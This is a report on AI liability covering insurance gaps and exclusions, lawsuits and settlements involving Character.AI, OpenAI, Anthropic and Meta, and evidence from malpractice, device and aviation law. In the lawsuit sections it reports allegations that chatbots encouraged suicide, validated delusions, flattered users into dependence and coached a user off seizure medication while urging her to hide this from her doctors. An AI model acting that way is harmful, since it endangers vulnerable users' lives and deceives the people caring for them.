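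Insurers call it silent cover when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk explicitly. Silent cover may account for more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents, according to an AIUC report described in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. It offers little protection against a catastrophe, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer will pay for a single mistake. If that limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

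Insurers are now trying to remove some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurers asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions that year. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff wrongly blamed a chatbot. Not every insurer that gets permission will use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to.

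Other changes are harder to notice. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing definitions in several kinds of policy at once, which can leave some losses that no policy covers. CSIS gives the example of a cyber policy that covers the actions of a "user". If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent that breaks into someone's system. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

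Specialist insurers have begun to sell the missing cover in small amounts. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a product that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurance can work for narrow promises like this, where the insurer can measure performance. Armilla sells cover for false or inaccurate output, up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million.

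To qualify for AIUC's insurance, a company must be certified under AIUC-1, a standard that sets safety and reliability requirements for AI agents. Outside evaluators test the company's agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a customer in February 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee and that another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They know the technology well but have close ties to the industry they want to insure.

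Certification linked to insurance may be more reliable than an ordinary audit, but only if the assessor loses money when the assessment is wrong. Armilla, for example, sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, so those insurers need to check that Armilla isn't approving too many risky customers.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the market is already encouraging safety. Small AI companies need insurance to win large customers, and they need safeguards to get insurance. This pressure is much weaker on frontier labs, because their customers have few alternatives. CSIS reports that large companies accept terms from the labs that they would refuse from other suppliers. OpenAI's standard business contract, for instance, caps most of its liability to a customer at the amount that customer paid over the previous 12 months.

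The labs have little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, which is about 0.2 percent of the money it said it had on its balance sheet a year later. Anthropic has warned investors that it may be unable to buy enough. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide frontier models. Both labs have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive might help a lab buy extra cover from reinsurers, which insure other insurers, but the lab would still bear any risk that the captive kept.

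### Proposals to make cover compulsory

No US law appears to require frontier labs to insure against the harm their models cause. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to introduce such a requirement, based on the nuclear industry's system. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil suggests amending it so that insurers would either do the audits or hire the auditors themselves.

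An insurance requirement would also need liability behind it, as Weil and Arnold pointed out. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their AI models. Victims would not have to prove that the AI model was defective.

Under such a rule, an insurer could not avoid paying by showing that the lab had been careful, so it would have more reason to prevent accidents. The bill would also let victims recover all their damages from any one frontier developer that helped build the model. If a small company modified a large lab's model and caused a disaster, the large lab's insurer might have to pay the small company's share. That insurer would want to know who could modify the model, and it might charge the lab a much higher premium if the lab published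 the weights.

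## What have AI companies changed after lawsuits and settlements?

Several technology companies have changed how they treat teenagers, distressed users or copyrighted books around the time people sued them. Lawsuits were rarely the only pressure, because legislators, regulators and journalists usually took up the same complaints. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a company that acts before paying anything can't be reacting to the payment, although it may be trying to avoid one.

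Four disputes have gone far enough to compare. Two are about chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, one is about pirated books, and one is about whether Instagram and YouTube harmed children. The last one has little to do with AI, but it has led to a jury verdict on product design and a settlement with most US states, some of which are now making similar claims against OpenAI.

### Character.AI stops open-ended chats with teenagers

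Character.AI runs an app where people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had helped to fund the company. She alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted his suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

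eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she sued, Character.AI announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters. The company had probably begun work on the measures before it saw the complaint, since engineers could hardly have designed them in a day. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

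In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. Conway let the company assert its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

In her ruling on products liability, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She decided only that the case could continue, and Garcia settled before the court reached the merits. Lawyers have summarised the ruling in different ways, each partly right. National Law Review writes that the judge found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* writes that she left the question open.

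On October 29, 2025, five months after the ruling, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would no longer be able to have open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit to zero by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). The company said teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. To catch minors who claim to be adults, it combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from November 25.

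According to The American Bazaar, Character.AI called the ban "the right thing to do" given the questions raised about teenagers and chatbots, and credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) instead points to the lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers.

That pressure had grown quickly. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before Character.AI announced its ban, two US senators introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors. The lawsuits had helped create this pressure. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified about their sons' deaths at a Senate hearing in September.

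The ban may also have cost Character.AI relatively little revenue. Fewer than 10 percent of its users said they were under 18, although some teenagers had presumably lied about their age. A company that earned most of its income from teenagers might have fought the lawsuits longer.

On January 7, 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. The settlements cover suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms (LexisNexis, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google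 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the companies paid or whether Character.AI promised to keep the ban. Secrecy also weakens the settlement's effect on other companies, because a lab has no figure to use when estimating what a similar death would cost it.

### OpenAI and the families of ChatGPT users

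Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

| Date | In court | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Raine's parents sue in San Francisco | Says it will improve its handling of distress and add parental controls |
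| September 2025 | | Announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | Updates its default model's responses to distress and appoints a panel of health experts |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits; lawyers ask a judge to coordinate them with *Raine* | Answers the Raines' complaint |
| January 2026 | Coordination hearing | Begins to roll out age prediction |
| February 2026 | The court coordinates 12 cases | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
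| June 2026 | Florida sues | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue, along with several families and users | |

OpenAI published its first plan on the day the Raines sued. The company cited recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT in a crisis and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later, it launched parental controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off some features. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it judges, using its systems and staff, that the teenager is in serious distress.

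Age prediction deals with teenagers whose parents never link an account. OpenAI estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18 and applies stricter rules to those it thinks are. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age. OpenAI announced the plan on September 16, the day of the Senate hearing. The lawsuit could explain the timing, but so could a wish to look responsible in front of Congress.

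The October update changed the model itself. OpenAI trained it with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and reported that in its own tests the new version gave 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of its standards for conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. The company also said it would add emotional dependence, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the basic safety tests it runs before a release.

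OpenAI had started some of this work before the Raines sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Early that August it introduced reminders to take a break and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependence. The lawsuit therefore can't explain why OpenAI became interested in the problem, but it more plausibly explains the parental controls, which OpenAI promised on the day the family sued and delivered within five weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, also says that OpenAI's and Character.AI's parental controls followed litigation, though she does not try to show that litigation caused them.

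### Why did OpenAI keep GPT-4o for so long?

Most of the early suits concern GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warmth. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. Paying customers complained, so OpenAI restored it for them within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

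Falling use is a plausible reason for retiring GPT-4o, and OpenAI had first tried to do so before any of these suits. The lawsuits may have made it less willing to keep serving the model's remaining customers. But they did not make it act quickly, since it kept offering GPT-4o for more than five months after the Raines sued.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, also blame GPT-4o for her death on February 12, the day before OpenAI removed the model. They allege that it drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. If that is true, the company could have reduced its legal risk by moving everyone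 to a newer model sooner, though this would have annoyed some of its most loyal customers.

A company might hesitate to improve a product during a lawsuit in case the plaintiff presents the improvement as an admission of fault. US courts generally prevent this in negligence cases, because judges do not want to discourage repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict products liability. The Raines make both kinds of claim, so they may be able to use the parental controls as evidence for their strict liability claim but not for their negligence claim. OpenAI introduced the controls anyway, which suggests it cared more about preventing further harm, lawsuits or bad press than about that risk.

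### The suits spread to bystanders and states

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the first eight cases that lawyers asked the San Francisco court to handle together. Five concern deaths, and in four the families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide. If a judge accepts that argument, the families will not need to show separately what a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

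OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court papers as a software-based service, according to National Law Review. Products liability covers products, not services, so this argument could defeat the families' product claims. Their negligence claims would remain. By early November 2026, neither side had announced a settlement in *Raine*, and the case had not reached a jury.

Some lawsuits also concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his own estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate, but he refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming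 ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged a user to harm someone else is a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm himself. A single conversation can therefore lead to two claims, which increases the lab's expected liability.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI with long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to flatter users into depending on them.

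Parts of these complaints go beyond ChatGPT's effect on teenagers. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They also cite the intrusion into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A win for Iowa could affect OpenAI's internal work on models before their release.

A lab can protect itself against claims over broken promises by spending what it said it would on safety, or by no longer making such promises, which is much cheaper. SB 53 limits the second option by requiring safety frameworks, but a developer can still write a vague one.

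The private plaintiffs want product changes as well as money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They sued more than a year after OpenAI launched its parental controls. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that the safeguards are still inadequate, but that claim has not yet been tested in court.

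### Anthropic and the pirated books

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. The main issue was fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on sales of the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled differently on how Anthropic used the books and how it obtained them.

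He ruled that training a model on books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce something different, and the authors did not allege that it had given users copies of their work. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

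In July he allowed the authors to represent everyone whose books were on the relevant lists of pirated copies. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proof of the owner's actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. About 480,000 works qualified, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. The settlement covers only past conduct. It gives Anthropic no licence to use the books in future and does not require the company to destroy or retrain any model.

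Anthropic had changed how it obtained books before anyone sued. In February 2024, six months before the suit, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find new ways of getting them. It then spent millions of dollars on printed copies. According to Alsup's order, the company had by then become less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons. This is unusually direct evidence that a lab changed how it got training data because it feared liability. Even so, Anthropic kept the pirated copies until the settlement required it to destroy them.

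The ruling gave labs a strong reason to buy the books they train on, but little reason to stop training on books. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, Anthropic could have bought and scanned all 480,000 books for about $10 million, less than a hundredth of what it agreed to pay.

Other labs do not have to follow the settlement, and one trial judge's ruling on fair use does not bind other courts. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models would hurt their sales, but he said that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that more than 100 copyright cases are pending against AI companies. A lab that buys every book it trains on could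 therefore still lose in court.

Most other labs reveal little about where their training data comes from, so it is hard to tell whether they have stopped using pirated books. Some have signed licences with publishers, but this isn't good evidence that the settlement changed their behaviour. OpenAI made its first large deals with news organisations in 2023, before the authors sued Anthropic, and a licence can also provide new articles that old book collections lack.

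Copyright may also affect what a model refuses to do. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, includes a rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override. Its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. Wan's parents argue that advice about medication should have been restricted just as strictly, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

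Liability could explain why OpenAI treated copied text and discussion of medicines differently. A publisher can collect fixed damages for each copied work, while a patient's family has to prove that the chatbot caused her death. But OpenAI also had good reasons apart from liability. Copied text is fairly easy to recognise, and banning it takes little away from most users. A ban on discussing medicines would block useful answers, as Ramakrishnan's example about safe doses shows.

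### Meta and YouTube lose over product design

Meta and Google both build frontier models, but they have faced much larger legal threats over social media. In the first test case in California state court, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Fortune (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

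On March 25, 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed or operated their services, that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, and that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent of each, according to MLex. The jurors voted 10 to 2 on every question, Good Morning America reports.

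K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling and beauty filters, to get around Section 230. On June 9 the trial judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects an appeals court to disagree.

For Meta, $4.2 million is trivial, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If it lost 3,000 of them for the same amount each, it would owe $12.6 billion. The day before the California verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for breaking state consumer law. New Mexico's judgments against the company later totaled more than $900 million, which it is also challenging, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement* (2026). Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that in May, Meta joined Google,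 TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal test case from a school district.

In a much larger case, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18 on behalf of a wider group. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from users under 13. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Eight days later, Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing.

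### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce as its own order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it on the day of the announcement, according to PPC Land (2026). Several terms depend on whether Meta's competitors accept similar restrictions.

| | If Meta's rivals do not follow | If YouTube, TikTok and Snap all do |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
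| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of those limits | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion, if its richest rivals also pay |

Only a parent can loosen the limits. Messages don't count towards the two hours, nor do videos at least 22 minutes long. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence most notifications during school hours and let teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. Most of the product changes are due by late February 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will help.

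Rules for teenagers achieve little if the company mistakes them for adults, so the judgment limits how often that can happen. If Meta uses an outside company's age checks, then within a year those checks must classify no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15, and 10 percent of those aged 16 or 17, as adults. Meta can instead build its own system, which is allowed more mistakes at first. These limits are far more precise than a promise to take reasonable care, and an auditor can check whether Meta meets them.

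Meta announced a larger total of about $18 billion. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the principal agreement allows for up to $17.1 billion, and a separate settlement with Texas adds more than $1 billion. Some of the money is unrelated to teenagers, including $459 million in PPC Land's breakdown to resolve older complaints that Facebook had shared users' private information with outsiders.

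Spreading the payments over ten years makes them easier for Meta to bear. The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the instalments are worth about $8.3 billion today. Meta (2026) told investors that it expected to record a third-quarter charge of about $10 billion for the whole agreement.

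### Why did Meta settle?

Meta presents the deal as a continuation of its earlier work for parents and teenagers. It points to Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024 with automatic protections such as private profiles. The states had sued in October 2023, so Teen Accounts may have been partly a response to the case.

James Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, believes that damaging evidence at the trial and a pending California bill pushed Meta to settle. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta wanted to stop the flood of lawsuits and get its competitors to adopt strict age checks. He doubts that it can stop the lawsuits, because individuals and school districts can still sue. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the settlement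 also spared Mark Zuckerberg from testifying. These motives are compatible, but the timing favours those tied to the trial, because Meta had negotiated with the states for more than two years and reached terms only after the jury had begun to hear witnesses.

Meta faces a problem like that of an AI lab that delays a release while its competitors go ahead. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses more if it acts alone. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the settlement's link to rivals as an apparent attempt to reduce that loss. The link also gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue the other companies. Two days after the deal, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would make similar changes, according to Swift's *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success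 of US states' deal* (2026).

Critics think the terms of Meta's settlement don't address the main problem. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that addictive design will remain profitable because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and sells young people's attention. Jennifer King, a privacy expert at Stanford, points out that teenagers will still be able to scroll endlessly. Within the time limit, Meta still has much the same financial reason to hold their attention.

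An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, so Meta can reject a candidate it expects to be harsh. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and competitors may learn very little from them.

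Jackson reports that some lawyers object that the First Amendment would have prevented a legislature or court from imposing several of the restrictions. A company can still agree to them in a settlement. This makes settlements a powerful way to change products, but it also lets a few attorneys general and one company write rules that no elected legislature has approved.

### Changes by choice and by agreement

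Among the settlements with known terms, only Anthropic's and Meta's required specific changes. Character.AI may have made promises in its secret settlement, and OpenAI has announced no settlement with the families.

| Company | Changes before any known payment | Changes required by a public agreement | Changes to training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, then no open-ended chat | None | The separate model |
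| OpenAI | Parental controls, age prediction, removal of GPT-4o | None | Training on distress, and extra tests before release |
| Anthropic | Buying and scanning printed books | Destruction of pirated files | The source of its books |
| Meta | Teen Accounts | Time limits, age checks, an auditor and other design changes | None |

In most of their voluntary changes, the companies added protection without giving up much business. ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent links an account, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only when few people were choosing it. Character.AI went further by cutting off a whole group of users from its main feature. Meta did not accept a daily limit until the trial had begun, probably because the limit would reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements.

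Anthropic's new way of getting books changed training more than anything in the other cases, but it did not make Anthropic's models safer. A model that learns chemistry from a purchased textbook could help a criminal as much as one that learns it from a pirated copy. OpenAI's training of its models to respond to users in distress is more relevant to safety. Neither change required a lab to give up a training run or hold back a more capable model.

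A company can also reverse a voluntary change more easily than one required by a settlement. OpenAI could weaken its parental controls at any time unless a law such as California's required them, whereas Meta would need the states and the court to agree before it dropped the time limits early. All eight states that sued OpenAI in October had joined the settlement with Meta seven weeks earlier. If they reach a similar deal with OpenAI, they could make its existing controls binding, which would cost the company little. They could also demand something it hasn't offered, such as the independent safety check that the Habib family wants before children can use ChatGPT.

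## Has liability made other industries safer?

Doctors, device makers and shipowners have faced lawsuits for much longer than AI companies have. Legislatures have raised or cut their liability on known dates, so researchers can check what happened to safety afterwards. More liability made little measurable difference to most hospital care, probably helped reduce oil spills, and may have made the owners of small aircraft less careful.

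### Malpractice suits and patient care

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 US studies of whether patients do better where doctors and hospitals face higher liability for careless treatment. The studies measured liability in several ways, including insurance premiums, paid claims and state laws that limit damages. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of repeat or avoidable hospital stays found a link.

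Seven of the 16 studies of childbirth found some benefit, but usually in only a few of their results. One of them ran 56 statistical models, and more liability was associated with better outcomes in two and worse outcomes in one. If liability had no effect, about three of 56 results would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold.

Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) argue that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it mixed subtle legal changes with measures such as premiums. Almost all the studies also compare more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen with no liability.

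Military hospitals allow a comparison of care with and without liability, because active-duty service members cannot sue military doctors for malpractice but other patients can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found no sign that this immunity led to more deaths, complications or readmissions. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that it did lead doctors to order fewer diagnostic procedures. Liability had apparently made doctors test more without measurably helping their patients. A lab might likewise run tests that would impress a jury but do little to make its models safer. However, Frakes and Gruber's study may understate what liability can do, because the government, not the doctor, pays when a military patient wins a malpractice claim.

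The main evidence that malpractice liability makes medical care safer comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black compared hospital records in those states and in 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years. After the caps, payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent and preventable injuries in hospital rose by about 16 percent (Needleman, 2022, *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*). Deaths did not clearly rise.

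The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version of the paper for Jotwell, found the result surprising because doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, insurance usually pays the claim, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on her own record. Engstrom also notes that the injury counts come from billing records, which miss some injuries, and that something else may have changed in the five states. Mello and colleagues call the study an outlier but found no obvious flaw in it beyond its narrow focus on one kind of cap.

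Needleman considers it the best study available and uses it to argue for raising California's cap. He also writes that all but one of the tort reform studies in the review linked lower liability to worse care, though some of the estimates were not statistically significant. This seems inconsistent with the review, which reports that at least three studies found significant results in the opposite direction. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence, conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages do not generally harm patients. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and a hospital association funded it. Overall, the caps may well have led to more non-fatal injuries in those five states, but changing the size of awards seems to have little effect on most care.

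Changing what courts expect of doctors may matter more than changing how much victims can recover. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improves when a state holds doctors to a higher standard of care. They found no decline after states capped damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. Mello and colleagues count the Frakes and Jena study as finding no effect, apparently because they looked only at its results on limits to what victims can recover. If the same is true of AI, a ruling that a lab must run a particular test could improve safety more than a larger award would.

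The weak results for doctors may also understate how strongly labs would respond. Mello and colleagues suggest moving liability from doctors to hospitals, which face more lawsuits, pay premiums that depend on their past claims and can change how everyone on staff works. A lab is more like a hospital than a doctor in these respects.

### Does liability encourage invention or stop it?

Liability can push a company to invent safer products, or it can make new products too risky to sell. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. It estimated that average liability costs raised research spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15 percent, while very high costs reduced research.

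Their comparison can't easily show which came first. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs, so inventive companies may attract more lawsuits. He accepts that cause and effect are difficult to separate. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer.

Later work by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used changes in state law to better identify cause and effect. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that they found 14 percent fewer medical device patents in states that had limited malpractice liability. A likely explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

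Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant that harmed many patients, went bankrupt in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. At about the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued other suppliers. Many suppliers stopped selling to makers of all types of implants, because these sales were too small to justify the legal risk.

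Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on US patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, to see what happened to other implants, such as heart valves. Implant patents fell by 36 percent after 1990 relative to patents for other medical devices. Implant patents by US companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered after four or five years.

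Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the value of any injuries avoided. They think something similar could happen in AI, where many start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers. A lab that feared lawsuits over medical advice might stop small health companies from using its model. The comparison has limits, because a lab designs its model and can often reduce the danger itself, whereas DuPont did not design the implants and could do little to make them safer.

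Lawsuits can also slow a company's product introductions without stopping its research. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, defendants introduced about 40 percent fewer new products of the kind in dispute. Their patenting and their introductions of other products showed no such fall, and introductions of the disputed kind recovered soon after the case ended.

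Medical devices introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less serious reported injuries than earlier ones. This is some of the best evidence that being sued makes a company's products safer, but a device that attracts thousands of lawsuits is probably unusually dangerous, so its replacement might have been safer anyway. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulated these companies throughout, which may explain some of the improvement.

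### A lawsuit and a car recall

The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of position while someone was driving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Brooke Melton died in one of these cars in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued. In 2013 their engineer discovered that GM had later changed the switch without changing its part number, which made the defect much harder to trace. GM settled with the family that September and began a recall in February 2014. According to Galasso and Luo, the company paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over the switches, which were linked to 124 deaths.

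The Meltons' suit probably brought the recall forward by exposing evidence that GM's own investigators had missed. Fear of lawsuits had not led to an earlier recall, though some GM engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated the failure, found that outside counsel had warned GM's legal staff about punitive damages. Those warnings did not reach the general counsel until 2014. Some employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. We can't tell from one case how often lawsuits lead to recalls, but this one shows that warnings about an expensive legal risk can fail to reach the people who could act on them.

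### Light aircraft after 1994

US manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blamed lawsuits, although fuel had also become more expensive and used aircraft were plentiful. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most lawsuits against a manufacturer over an aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, helped by a strong economy.

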